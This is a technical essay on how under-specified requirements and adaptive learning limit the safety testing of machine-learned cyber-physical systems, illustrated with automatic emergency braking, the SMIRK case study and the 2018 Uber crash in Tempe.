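# Under-specification in adaptive systems and the limits of testing machine-learned behaviour for safety

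## Background: specifications, adaptation and safety evidence

A machine-learned system is under-specified when the written description of acceptable behaviour, or the data used in place of one, allows behaviour that people would reject. Under-specification matters most in cyber-physical systems, where software senses and moves things in the physical world. NIST, the US standards agency, defines these systems in *cyber-physical systems CPS* as "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components". Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart electricity grid as examples. Others include insulin pumps that set doses from their own glucose readings and airliners on autopilot. A wrong output from a spam filter may lose someone an email, but in these systems it can kill, sometimes before anyone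 has had time to look at it.

### From hazard to test

Conventional safety engineering derives its tests from the harms a system could cause. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of steps. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, devise safeguards and write these down as safety requirements. They then build the system, check it against those requirements, and monitor it in service.

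SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for country roads, is a small and unusually well-documented case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it to run in a car simulator and published the code with the whole safety argument. They warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake without cause ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract.

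A requirement is what people need the system to do or avoid in the world, whether or not anybody has written it down. Here people need the car not to run anyone over, and not to stop suddenly for a traffic cone. A specification is a written statement of which behaviours are acceptable, precise enough to check a system against. Borg and colleagues derived the specification from the requirements in stages. Their top-level statement requires the car to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The detector's role begins when the radar puts a collision less than four seconds away, assuming that car and pedestrian keep their present speed and direction. At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK allows for, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds. Lower-level statements set numerical limits for the component that recognises pedestrians. For instance, it may miss at most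 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it must locate those it finds to within 50 centimetres.

Such numbers mean little without the operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the system has to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

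Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the system serve the actual need. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, SMIRK's specification covers only upright pedestrians, so a version that drove over a person lying in the road could still pass verification. Finding this gap in the specification would require validation, because pedestrians sometimes fall in the road.

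In a conventional project, the specification defines the correct result of every test before anyone runs it. For example, the US rule *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR (the online federal code), requires a car approaching a pedestrian mannequin to warn the driver and brake automatically so that it does not hit the mannequin. In a separate test for false alarms, the car must not automatically brake sharply for a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and neither result needs interpretation. The test conditions are just as explicit. The surface must be dry and even, there must be no rain or fog, and the light must be either at least 2,000 lux (daylight) or at most 0.2 lux (near-total darkness). Dusk and most lit streets fall between those two ranges, so a car can pass without anyone having tested it in those conditions.

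### Components fitted to data

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of programming it rule by rule. Engineers use one when they cannot write the rules themselves. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers collect many pictures, label the pedestrians in each, and use an optimisation procedure to search for a function that reproduces the labels.

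In the standard notation, which Varshney and Alemzadeh follow, *x* is an input such as a camera image, *y* the right answer, *h* the function under construction and *L* a loss, a number that grows with the distance between *h*(*x*) and *y*. Ideally *h* would have the smallest possible average loss over everything the car will ever meet:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)]$$

Nobody knows the probabilities behind that average. Training therefore minimises a substitute, the average over the *m* examples that the engineers happen to have:

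$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the loss is an abstract measure of error, not of injury. A situation missing from the *m* examples also adds nothing to the sum.

SMIRK's detector is an off-the-shelf neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, which the team trained with ten passes over a set of simulated images. Given a new image, the network returns boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score. The engineers chose to count only boxes that score above 0.448. A lower threshold would mean fewer missed pedestrians but more ghost braking.

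Engineers test whether the fit carries over to new cases by scoring the component on held-out data, which was not used in training. Borg and colleagues split their data by the pedestrians' appearance. The network trained on three figures from the simulator's catalogue, two men and a woman in office clothes of varying formality. Engineers from a company that had not helped build the network ran the final test, which used three new figures: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. In the images with a pedestrian or object within 50 metres, the detector failed to report a pedestrian in 0.18% of cases, far below the permitted 7%. To prevent ghost braking, the team had also added an outlier check, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. It reduced false detections but also rejected some real pedestrians, which raised the miss rate to 3.2%.

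For a component like this, training examples replace much of the written specification. The National Academies go further and call the data the component's specification, one that "will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect every possible input. The lack of a full specification also makes testing harder. Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* cites a survey in which engineers named the missing "oracle", a source of the right output for each input, among their main difficulties with machine learning.

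A simulator provides a kind of oracle, because the software placed the pedestrian and records the position, but scoring detections is still awkward. SMIRK's testers counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. A box around the right person but much too large therefore counted as an error, although braking for it would have been correct.

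### Three forms of adaptation

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour depends on data, either because engineers used data to set it before release or because data continue to change it afterwards. Adaptive systems take three forms, which differ in what a tester can access.

SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters stayed fixed after the ten training passes, so every later test examined the same function that the simulated car would use. Test results for such a fixed system remain true of it, at least under the conditions of the test.

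Other systems change between releases. Tesla retrains the neural networks in its driver-assistance software, partly on video from customers' cars, and sends out new versions over the air. The National Academies consider such a cycle necessary wherever machines work in an open world, where they keep encountering things the training data lacked. In their "outer loop", engineers detect the novelty (a new type of vehicle, say), collect examples of it, retrain the system and modify its other parts accordingly. Each release is therefore a somewhat different system from the one tested last year.

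A system may also adapt in operation, without an engineer reviewing each change. The third X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, had a Honeywell flight controller that adjusted its own gains in flight (a gain is the strength with which a controller responds to a given error). No single setting would work throughout the flight, because the same movement of a control surface has a large effect in thick air and almost none at the edge of space. The controller adapted using data from the flight itself, without a neural network or a training set. In machine learning, adapting during operation is called online learning, and Pullum says it needs monitoring so that the system's exploration does not lead it into unsafe states. A ground test covers such a system's current settings, and perhaps the rule by which they change, but not the settings it will have reached later in the flight.

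### A pedestrian, a detector and a target

Automatic emergency braking is a good running example because the harm is obvious and the systems are already widely used. Twenty manufacturers have completed a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), an announcement from IIHS, an American road-safety institute. The federal rule is stricter than the pledge, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) gives the official estimate that it would save at least 360 lives a year. The rule is due to apply to most new cars from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, proposed delaying it until September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests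 had shown that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

Suppose a car has a learned pedestrian detector and brakes when the detector reports a person in the car's path. A dangerous situation is one in which the car will hit somebody unless it brakes. The system misses the situation if the detector fails to trigger the brakes in time. The target is at most one miss in 100,000 dangerous situations, an illustrative figure not taken from any regulation.

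SMIRK's 0.18% is a rate per image, so it cannot be compared with that target, even roughly. The camera delivers ten images a second, so a four-second approach yields about forty. Misses in those images are not independent of one another. If they were, a detector that failed on 0.18% of images would practically never fail on all forty. The test results of Borg and colleagues allow a rough check of independence. Within 80 metres, the detector missed a pedestrian in about 0.13% of images. If those misses were independent, two or more would occur in the same run of five consecutive images about once in 56,000 runs. The testers found this about once in 760 runs, over seventy times as often.

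Misses cluster because whatever causes the detector to miss a pedestrian in one image is usually still there a tenth of a second later. In SMIRK's case, the cause seems to have been the edge of the image. The detector missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres and 165 who were partly out of the frame, presumably the same ones. Those misses made up 16% of all the images of people entering or leaving the field of view, and a person stepping into the road first appears at its edge.

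A missed detection is different from a collision. The team also ran 25 simulated encounters with the complete system, and the brakes came on at the first possible moment in every one. In two of them, the car still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 metres away.

### Evidence for a safety claim

Several kinds of evidence could help show whether the car meets its target. In a controlled experiment, engineers change one thing, such as the lighting or the random numbers used to start training, and observe the effect while holding the rest constant. In statistical testing, they measure how often the system fails in a sample of situations and infer a failure rate for the rest. In simulation, they observe a model of the car and the street in encounters too rare or dangerous to stage. Fleet records show what happened to real cars among real people on the roads where those cars drove.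 A mathematical proof establishes, without observing the car, that a model of the system cannot do a certain forbidden thing under stated assumptions. Experts use their experience to judge the system from its design, the hazard analysis and the other results. Developers commonly assemble all this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Experiments, test samples, simulator runs and fleet records all consist of cases somebody has run or recorded. The car will meet other cases, and it may be running different software by then. The question of sufficiency is whether such cases, in any number people could realistically collect, can justify the claim of at most one miss in 100,000 throughout the operational design domain, or whether that claim must also depend on proof and on judgement about situations nobody has tried.

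## Why adaptation leaves behaviour under-specified

Tested cases can support a claim about untested ones only if something connects the two. In conventional software, the specification provides much of that connection. It gives the right response for both, so engineers can check the program's logic against it even for situations they have not tested. Learned components mostly lack this connection because engineers tend to use learning where they could not write a specification.

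### A specification as a relation

Formally, a specification is a relation that gives, for each situation *x*, the set *S*(*x*) of responses that the system may produce. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) applies this idea to the written rules by which computers communicate. It calls a point where the rules allow two or more next steps a "fork". Two programs can follow the rules at a fork and still disagree.

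Many forks are harmless. A specification may let a car brake slightly harder or slightly more gently for the same pedestrian, and nobody minds which it does. Let *A*(*x*) be the set of responses that people would accept in situation *x*. A specification leaves a system under-specified if, for at least one situation in the operational design domain, it permits something unacceptable:

$$S(x) \not\subseteq A(x)$$

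Nobody has a list of *A*(*x*) for every *x*. People can usually tell whether a response was acceptable once they see the case, but that doesn't mean they can write the rule beforehand. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A definition that mentions two legs and an upright posture leaves out wheelchair users and crawling toddlers, and each correction tends to reveal another exception. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest. Learned components therefore end up in the parts of a system that lack a full specification.

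ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, assumes that each component has complete safety requirements, so that engineers can verify every design step against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods that the standard recommends, giving more weight to those it recommends strongly, and found that only about half remained usable without a specification. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) states that without a specification it is difficult or impossible to judge whether a system works as intended.

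Training data then stand in for the missing relation. Each labelled example fixes the permitted response in one situation and leaves it open in all others. Ten thousand labelled pictures cover ten thousand situations, whereas the rule "brake for any person in the car's path" covers an unlimited number, including ones its author never imagined. Salay and Czarnecki therefore argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. They add that the examples are not guaranteed to be representative and that dangerous cases are often rare among them.

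### Eight rules that fit the same data

A small case shows how much the training examples leave open. It is adapted from the textbook *Learning From Data* (Abu Mostafa, 2012), with braking in place of the book's abstract symbols. Suppose the software receives three facts about a person near the road: whether they are in the car's path or beside the road, whether they are upright or lying down, and whether it is day or night. Three yes/no features give 2³ = 8 situations, and the training data cover five of them. In the table, B means that a rule brakes and a dash means that it does not.

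| Situation | Label in the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In path, upright, day | brake | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| In path, upright, night | brake | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Beside road, upright, day | do not brake | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Beside road, upright, night | do not brake | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Beside road, lying, day | do not brake | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
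| In path, lying, day | none | B | B | B | B | – | – | – | – |
| In path, lying, night | none | B | B | – | – | B | B | – | – |
| Beside road, lying, night | none | B | – | B | – | B | – | B | – |

All eight rules fit the data perfectly. Rule 2, the one people want, brakes for anyone in the path. Rule 8 brakes for anyone upright in the path but drives over people who have fallen. If the test cases come from the same five situations, both rules score 100%, however many tests the engineers run. In each of the three uncovered situations, four rules brake and four do not, so the data give no reason to expect one response over the other.

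More data narrow the choice of rules, but slowly. *Is Learning Feasible?* (Chan, 2020), a university lecture, works through a version with six known situations, which still leaves four rules that fit. In general, *n* yes/no features give 2ⁿ situations, and data covering *m* of them leave 2 to the power (2ⁿ − *m*) rules that fit. Twenty features, far fewer than a camera image has, give 1,048,576 situations. A million different labelled examples would leave 48,576 of these uncovered, and the number of rules that fit would have more than 14,000 digits.

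Learning nevertheless works much of the time, and Abu Mostafa explains why. Suppose engineers fix a rule in advance and then try it on *N* situations drawn independently and at random from those it will meet in use. Let *ν* be the share of errors in the sample and *μ* the true share. For any margin *ε*, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives

$$P(|\nu - \mu| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}$$

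A large random sample therefore probably gives nearly the right error rate. But it doesn't show which situations the errors fall in, and the guarantee holds only if the sample is random. Suppose one dangerous situation in a million involves a person lying down. Rule 8 would then meet the target of one miss in 100,000 while never braking for those people. If the share were one in a thousand, Rule 8 would miss 100 times as often as the target allows, yet a test set containing only upright pedestrians would still show no misses.

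### Needs that nobody wrote down

A vehicle's behaviour on the road can be under-specified for three reasons. People may never have written down a need, the training pipeline may be able to produce many equally good models, or the system may change after engineers have gathered their evidence.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an example of an unwritten need. On 18 March 2018 an automated test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software predicted an object's path partly from a "goal" typical of that type of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along it. The software assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their observed movement and only while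 it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019).

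The safety operator was also streaming a television show that night, and the software delayed emergency braking for a second as a precaution against false alarms. But pedestrians were foreseeable there. The city counted 66 one day that June on a stretch with no sidewalk, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. A better classifier might have saved the woman, but testing the classifier alone would not have shown that the designers had failed to account for jaywalkers.

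Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call this difference between intended and specified function a "semantic gap". They attribute it partly to open environments, which contain conditions that designers do not know about and perhaps could not have known about. They also attribute it to the transfer of decisions to machines, because some of those decisions used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement that nobody can specify.

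### Many models with the same score

Writing a requirement down does not train the model to meet it. If the engineers in the braking example added "brake for people lying in the road" to their requirements but kept the same five kinds of training data, all eight rules would still fit that data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define this problem as a property of the training pipeline, the whole procedure that produces a learned component. The pipeline receives data drawn from a probability distribution *P* and picks a function *h* from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible functions. It does so by approximately minimising the risk $R_P(h)$, the average loss over data drawn from *P*. Engineers then check the result on held-out data from the same *P*. D'Amour and colleagues call the pipeline underspecified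 if it could return many functions with similar risk. They write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of these near-optimal functions. With *ε* for a difference in risk too small to matter, one can write the set as

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{h \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(h) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon\}$$

In the braking example, $\mathcal{F}$ contains all 256 possible rules for the eight situations, *P* gives weight only to the five covered situations, and $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains the eight rules in the table.

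Having many near-optimal functions does no harm if they all behave acceptably in use. The danger arises under distribution shift, when the situations in use differ from those in training or testing. Functions that agreed under *P* may then disagree, and something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that started the training, will have determined which one is in the car. D'Amour and colleagues found such disagreements in pipelines for images, language and medical records.

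They separate this from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong behaviour scores well on the training data. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. The ink predicted the label, so the best-scoring function had to use it, and identically trained copies would probably share the fault. An underspecified pipeline can instead return copies with different faults, so examining one copy thoroughly reveals much less about the next. However, if $\mathcal{F}^*$ already contains a well-behaved function, engineers can choose it without losing any held-out performance, provided they have some further requirement to choose it by.

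### Changes after the tests

Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observe in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that most processes for defining requirements assume the requirements are fixed and complete before the system starts operating. They list the main industry standards and regulations for drones and find that none covers the machine-learned flight systems then in development.

Retraining can change which of several equally good models is selected. Suppose the tested release follows Rule 2, and the engineers retrain it on new images that show only the five familiar situations. The next release may follow Rule 8 and have an identical score. Retraining can therefore fill gaps in the data, but it also makes the evidence from earlier tests out of date.

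One way to handle adaptation is to check the system again after every change. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) describes software agents that adapt their plans while running. Each plan is a finite-state automaton, a list of states and the permitted moves between them. After every adaptation, the software verifies the plan again and repairs it if it breaks a constraint. This works because the constraints are written in a form that a program can check. No such constraint exists for "recognise pedestrians", so engineers can only repeat their tests, which still omit the same situations.

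A system that never changes can also become unsuitable. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a powered mobility aid for a disabled child. As the child's skills develop, the right amount of help changes, so behaviour that was acceptable last year may not be acceptable now.

### When leaving things open is a virtue

Engineers who use formal methods, which apply mathematical logic to prove programs correct, leave things open on purpose. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, describe a formal specification as picking out a family of possible implementations. Choosing one of them and proving that it belongs to the family is called refinement. If the specification is to sort a list, any sorting algorithm will do. Likewise, one can specify the whole-number square root *r* of *n* by

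$$r^2 \le n < (r+1)^2$$

without a word about how to compute it. The programmer can then choose a fast method, or replace it later, and nobody needs to rewrite the specification. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes this openness in the same way, as a means of setting aside details of implementation.

Under-specification is an advantage as long as every permitted implementation is acceptable. In the notation above, this requires both that *S*(*x*) lie inside *A*(*x*) for every situation that can arise and that the "response" include everything about the behaviour that people care about.

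A specification may not cover a situation that does arise. Jaeger and Hardin specify an operation that returns the contents of a file, on the condition that the file exists. In the mathematics, whoever uses the operation is responsible for meeting that condition. On a real computer, someone may still request a missing file. A malicious programmer could make the program respond by creating a hidden file containing secret data, and the proof of correctness would still be valid.

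The specification may also describe responses too coarsely. Jaeger and Hardin's example is an airlock whose two doors must never both be open. In the method they use, the proof covers the state of the doors before and after each operation, but not during it. A programmer could therefore write an "open door 1" operation that also opens door 2, waits, and locks it again before finishing. A similar problem arises with confidentiality, which depends on how a program arrives at its output. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a standard form of refinement accepts a program that compromises security.

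For almost every input outside its data, a learned component's correct behaviour is unspecified, as in the missing-file example. Its timing may be unspecified too, as in the airlock example, since a label on a single image does not specify how soon the detector must report the person. Jaeger and Hardin needed a malicious programmer to make their examples go wrong, because an honest one would normally choose a sensible reading of an incomplete instruction. Training can go wrong without malice, because the optimisation procedure compares functions by their scores, and Rule 8 scores as well as Rule 2 on the five covered situations.

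### Smoothness and built-in preferences

No real learning method treats the eight rules alike. Every method has inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some functions over others, and could not generalise without them. For example, if the pipeline can return only rules that depend on a single feature, "brake if the person is in the path" is the only one that fits the five examples, and it is also the right one.

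This is a good objection, and such a preference explains much of the success of machine learning, but it has to suit the problem. If the data had lacked the two situations with upright people beside the road, "brake if the person is upright" would have fitted as well. A vehicle following that rule would brake for every upright person on the pavement and fail to brake for people lying in the road.

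Smoothness is a more general preference: similar situations should get similar responses. The National Academies say that the safety of a learned component depends on assuming something of this kind, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs. In the table, we can treat two situations as neighbours if they differ in one feature, and give each unlabelled situation the majority label of its labelled neighbours. For a person lying in the path at night, the only labelled neighbour is labelled "brake". For a person lying beside the road at night, both labelled neighbours are labelled "don't brake". For a person lying in the path by day, there is a tie, because the upright person in the path is labelled "brake" and the person lying beside the road is labelled "don't brake". Smoothness therefore cuts the eight rules to two, 2 and 6, which differ on whether to brake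 in this last case.

Real detectors also have to measure similarity between images, where a small change in the pixels can mean a large change in the danger. Rueß and Burton note that neural networks can respond unpredictably to small changes in input. D'Amour and colleagues show that pipelines identical in everything but the random seed can return functions that rely on different shortcuts, so a modern network's built-in preferences do not reliably determine which function training returns. The National Academies add that the training data must vary in every way that will matter in use, and that nobody can check this before deployment. Built-in preferences do narrow the choice of function, often by a great deal, but a safety argument that relies on them needs evidence that they are the right ones, and a high held-out score does not provide it.

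### Human drivers

Human drivers have no complete specification either. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left promptly without cutting in, but gives no distance. People learn what the rule means from an instructor, pass a short test, and drive for decades. If society accepts that, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

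The objection shows that safe driving does not require a complete written specification, but it is less convincing as a defence of testing machines the way we test people. A driving test can be short because the examiner and the candidate already share a great deal of understanding. Someone who stops for a standing pedestrian will almost certainly stop for one who has fallen over, so the examiner does not need to test both cases. In the table's terms, the candidate already follows Rule 2 before the test. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that much of driver training covers special cases, and that much of the licensing test checks whether candidates interpret the rules in the same way.

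They also give an example of what happens without common sense. A specification for a warehouse robot requires that the robot never hit a wall. Engineers give it to a program that constructs controllers automatically, and the program reports that no controller can comply. The specification doesn't include the fact that walls stay still, which a human worker would take for granted, so in the worst case a wall moves and hits the robot. The result changes once the engineers add this fact.

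Machines may still turn out to be safer drivers than people, since they do not get drunk or look at their phones. Showing this would require evidence from their own driving record. Passing the same test as people would not be enough, because the test relies on abilities that the machine may lack. A strange blind spot in a widely used software release can also endanger more people than the same blind spot in one driver, because every car running the release has it.

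### Specifying only what matters for safety

A specification may not need to cover the full relation. A car can misjudge a pedestrian's age or mistake a cyclist for a motorcyclist without hurting anyone, so it may be enough to specify the few things it must never do. Rueß and Burton apply this idea to emergency braking by requiring that braking always keep the car within a set of known safe states, which they call a safety envelope. In the table, the single written rule "brake for anyone in the path" eliminates six of the eight candidates. The remaining two, Rule 1 and Rule 2, differ only in that Rule 1 also brakes for someone lying beside the road at night.

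That is a large gain from one sentence, and it makes partial specification the most promising of the three replies. But the remaining error is ghost braking, which the SMIRK team judged potentially fatal. A safety specification must therefore also define when *not* to brake, which is harder to do in a sentence. People also want more from a car than avoiding collisions. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine an automated vehicle in a market square full of people wandering across the road. The safest course is to wait until the way is completely clear, which may take a long time, while a human driver would creep forward. Any rule that permits creeping has to include assumptions about what the people in the square will do, and the car's safety depends on how accurate those assumptions are.

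The written rule also refers to "anyone in the path", so the car has to detect whether a person is there. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects and their relations, whereas the sensors deliver pixels. If the detector misses a person lying in the road, a program that checks the rule against the detector's output will not detect a violation. Replacing "anyone" with "any solid object" would avoid the need to define a person, but it would make the car brake for the steel plates that the federal test requires it to ignore. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers as another source of false radar readings.

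Zheng and colleagues want perception components to include statements of the conditions under which their outputs should hold, and to return "unknown" when those conditions fail or the uncertainty grows too large. A car could then slow down for something it cannot identify. They note that these statements record assumptions and intended properties, and are not guarantees in themselves. The component still has to detect its own uncertainty, and a detector that classifies a fallen pedestrian as a shadow with high confidence will not return "unknown".

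## Ways to specify a system that adapts

Engineers who cannot write a complete specification can still write part of one. The table shows six ways to write one requirement from the braking example, that the car must brake for a person in its path even if the person is lying down. The numbers are illustrative.

| Form | The requirement in that form |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Whatever the system has learned, the car must not drive into a person in its path. |
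| Deliberate slack | The car must stop before it reaches a person in its path, braking as close as possible to 3 m/s². |
| Partial specification | Whether a person is upright or lying down must not change the decision to brake. |
| Error rate | The system may miss at most one in 100,000 dangerous situations in which the person is lying down. |
| Comparison with people | The system must miss no more people than an attentive driver would in the same situations. |
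| Data requirement | The training images must include people lying in the path and beside the road, by day and by night. |

### Limits that hold whatever the system learns

A fixed limit on the whole car remains valid after any retraining or self-adjustment, but the people building the detector cannot check their component against it. They first have to turn it into limits on parts of the system.

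Engineers could limit the settings that learning may change. If a controller adjusts only a few gains, they can often calculate which values keep it stable and forbid the rest. Nobody can do this for the 7.5 million parameters of SMIRK's detector, because no known rule connects the value of any one parameter to a missed pedestrian.

Engineers could instead limit the errors that the rest of the car has to tolerate. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* introduces contracts that describe the perception errors a controller can act on without breaking its safety conditions, and tests them on an electric vehicle that follows a lane and a farm robot that follows rows of crops. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a controller that would be safe if perception were perfect, and uses such a contract to correct the output of a real, imperfect detector.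 *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, splits the problem in a similar way, using "assume-guarantee" reasoning. Engineers show that the rest of the system is safe as long as the network's outputs meet some assumption, and treat whether the outputs meet it as a separate question.

A contract for the braking example might allow an error of up to 50 centimetres in a pedestrian's position, and the controller would then stop half a metre earlier. This works only if the detector has found the pedestrian. A missed pedestrian has no estimated position, so the contract would also have to limit misses, which brings back the difficulty of specifying the detector.

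### Requirements with deliberate slack

*RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) presents a language for writing requirements that need to hold only as far as conditions allow. A conventional requirement uses the word SHALL, and the system either meets it or fails. RELAX adds phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE and AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO a given quantity. For example, a requirement to synchronise an office worker's phones and computer every 30 minutes can be relaxed to "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes. The software can then wait longer when the network is down, and nobody has to list every possible breakdown beforehand.

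These phrases have an exact meaning in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. For instance, "roughly two" might be true to degree 1 at exactly 2, with the degree falling in a straight line to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5, so that 2.25 is roughly two to degree 0.5. A fuzzy degree expresses how far one second counts as early enough, not the probability that the car brakes within a second.

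In the table, only comfort can be relaxed. From 60 km/h, a car braking at 3 m/s² needs about 46 metres to stop. If someone steps out 25 metres ahead, it has to brake at about 5.6 m/s², which the requirement permits. Relaxing the moment of braking would be dangerous, because the degree to which a response is AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE starts at 1 and falls with delay but never reaches 0. If engineers set it to 1/(1 + *t*) after *t* seconds, a car that began braking four seconds late, at the moment of impact, would still meet the requirement to degree 0.2.

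The first step of the RELAX procedure guards against this. Engineers identify the requirements that must always hold, such as safety properties, and leave them strict. For the others, they write down the relevant facts about the environment (ENV), what the system can monitor (MON), how the monitored quantities reveal those facts (REL), and which requirements depend on one another (DEP). In the office, motion sensors reveal where the worker is. In the car, the environmental fact is the pedestrian's position and the monitored quantity is the camera image. The relation between them is whatever the detector has learned, so engineers can label it REL but have no specification for it.

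### Partial specifications of a learned component

Salay and Czarnecki advise engineers to use machine learning only for tasks they cannot specify completely. In their view, conventional software should detect obstacles within 10 meters because that task can be completely specified, whereas detecting pedestrians cannot. For the learned part, they recommend writing the strongest partial specification possible and adding requirements on the data.

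A partial specification is a condition that every input and its output must satisfy, including inputs outside the training data. If *F* is the learned function, the condition has the form

$$\text{for every input } I:\quad \mathrm{pre}(I) \Rightarrow \mathrm{post}(I, F(I))$$

A specification can require that whenever an input meets a precondition, the input and output together meet a postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each such input, but a partial one may allow several. For example, engineers might require a pedestrian detector to report a pedestrian for anything standing with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, and never for anything eight feet tall or more. A person lying in the road meets neither condition, so the detector may give either answer. The conditions also rely on words like "torso", which is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".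 Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

Invariances avoid some of this difficulty. An invariance requires that a certain change *g* to the input leave the output the same:

$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

Salay and Czarnecki's examples include invariance to moving a pedestrian sideways in the image, changing the lighting and adding snow. Engineers can test an invariance without defining what a pedestrian is, because they only need to compare the outputs before and after the change.

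An invariance can narrow the choice of rule. Eight braking rules fitted the five labelled situations in the previous section. If engineers also require the same decision by day and by night, only Rule 2, which people want, and Rule 8, under which the vehicle drives over anyone who has fallen, remain. If they instead require the same decision for upright and lying people, only Rule 2 remains. Both invariances sound sensible, but only the second removes Rule 8, and somebody has to think of it. The second is also harder to test. Engineers can darken a photograph with simple arithmetic on the pixels, but to show a standing person lying down they need a simulator or an image-generating model, and someone must then check that the result is realistic.

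### Error rates and comparisons with people

An error-rate target allows the detector to fail sometimes but limits how often. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as a form of measurement and proposes using its uncertainty as a performance measure for defining safety requirements.

Separate targets for each situation would rule out Rule 8, which can meet an overall target if fallen pedestrians are rare enough. But they cover only the situations that engineers list, and the list grows quickly. Four postures, three kinds of light and five kinds of weather make 60 combinations, each of which needs its own evidence.

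The targets should also follow from what the car has to do. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in Britain in daylight. It derives three targets for the detector from the requirement that the car stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, locate them to within 50 centimetres, and miss any given pedestrian in no more than one image in five.

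The 50 metres is based on a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by 20 km/h every second, so the car stops in three seconds. It would travel 50 metres in that time at constant speed, but needs only 25 metres to stop with steady braking. The extra 25 metres is a safety margin that gives the system 1.5 more seconds to react.

Allowing one miss in five images is riskier. Gauerhof and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the next component ignores changes that last for a single image, but their wording does not require the misses to be isolated. The camera takes 30 images a second, or 90 while a car covers those 50 metres at full speed, so 18 misses would be permitted. If all 18 came in a row, the car would travel 10 metres without detecting the person. SMIRK's misses did tend to cluster, so a safer requirement would also limit consecutive misses.

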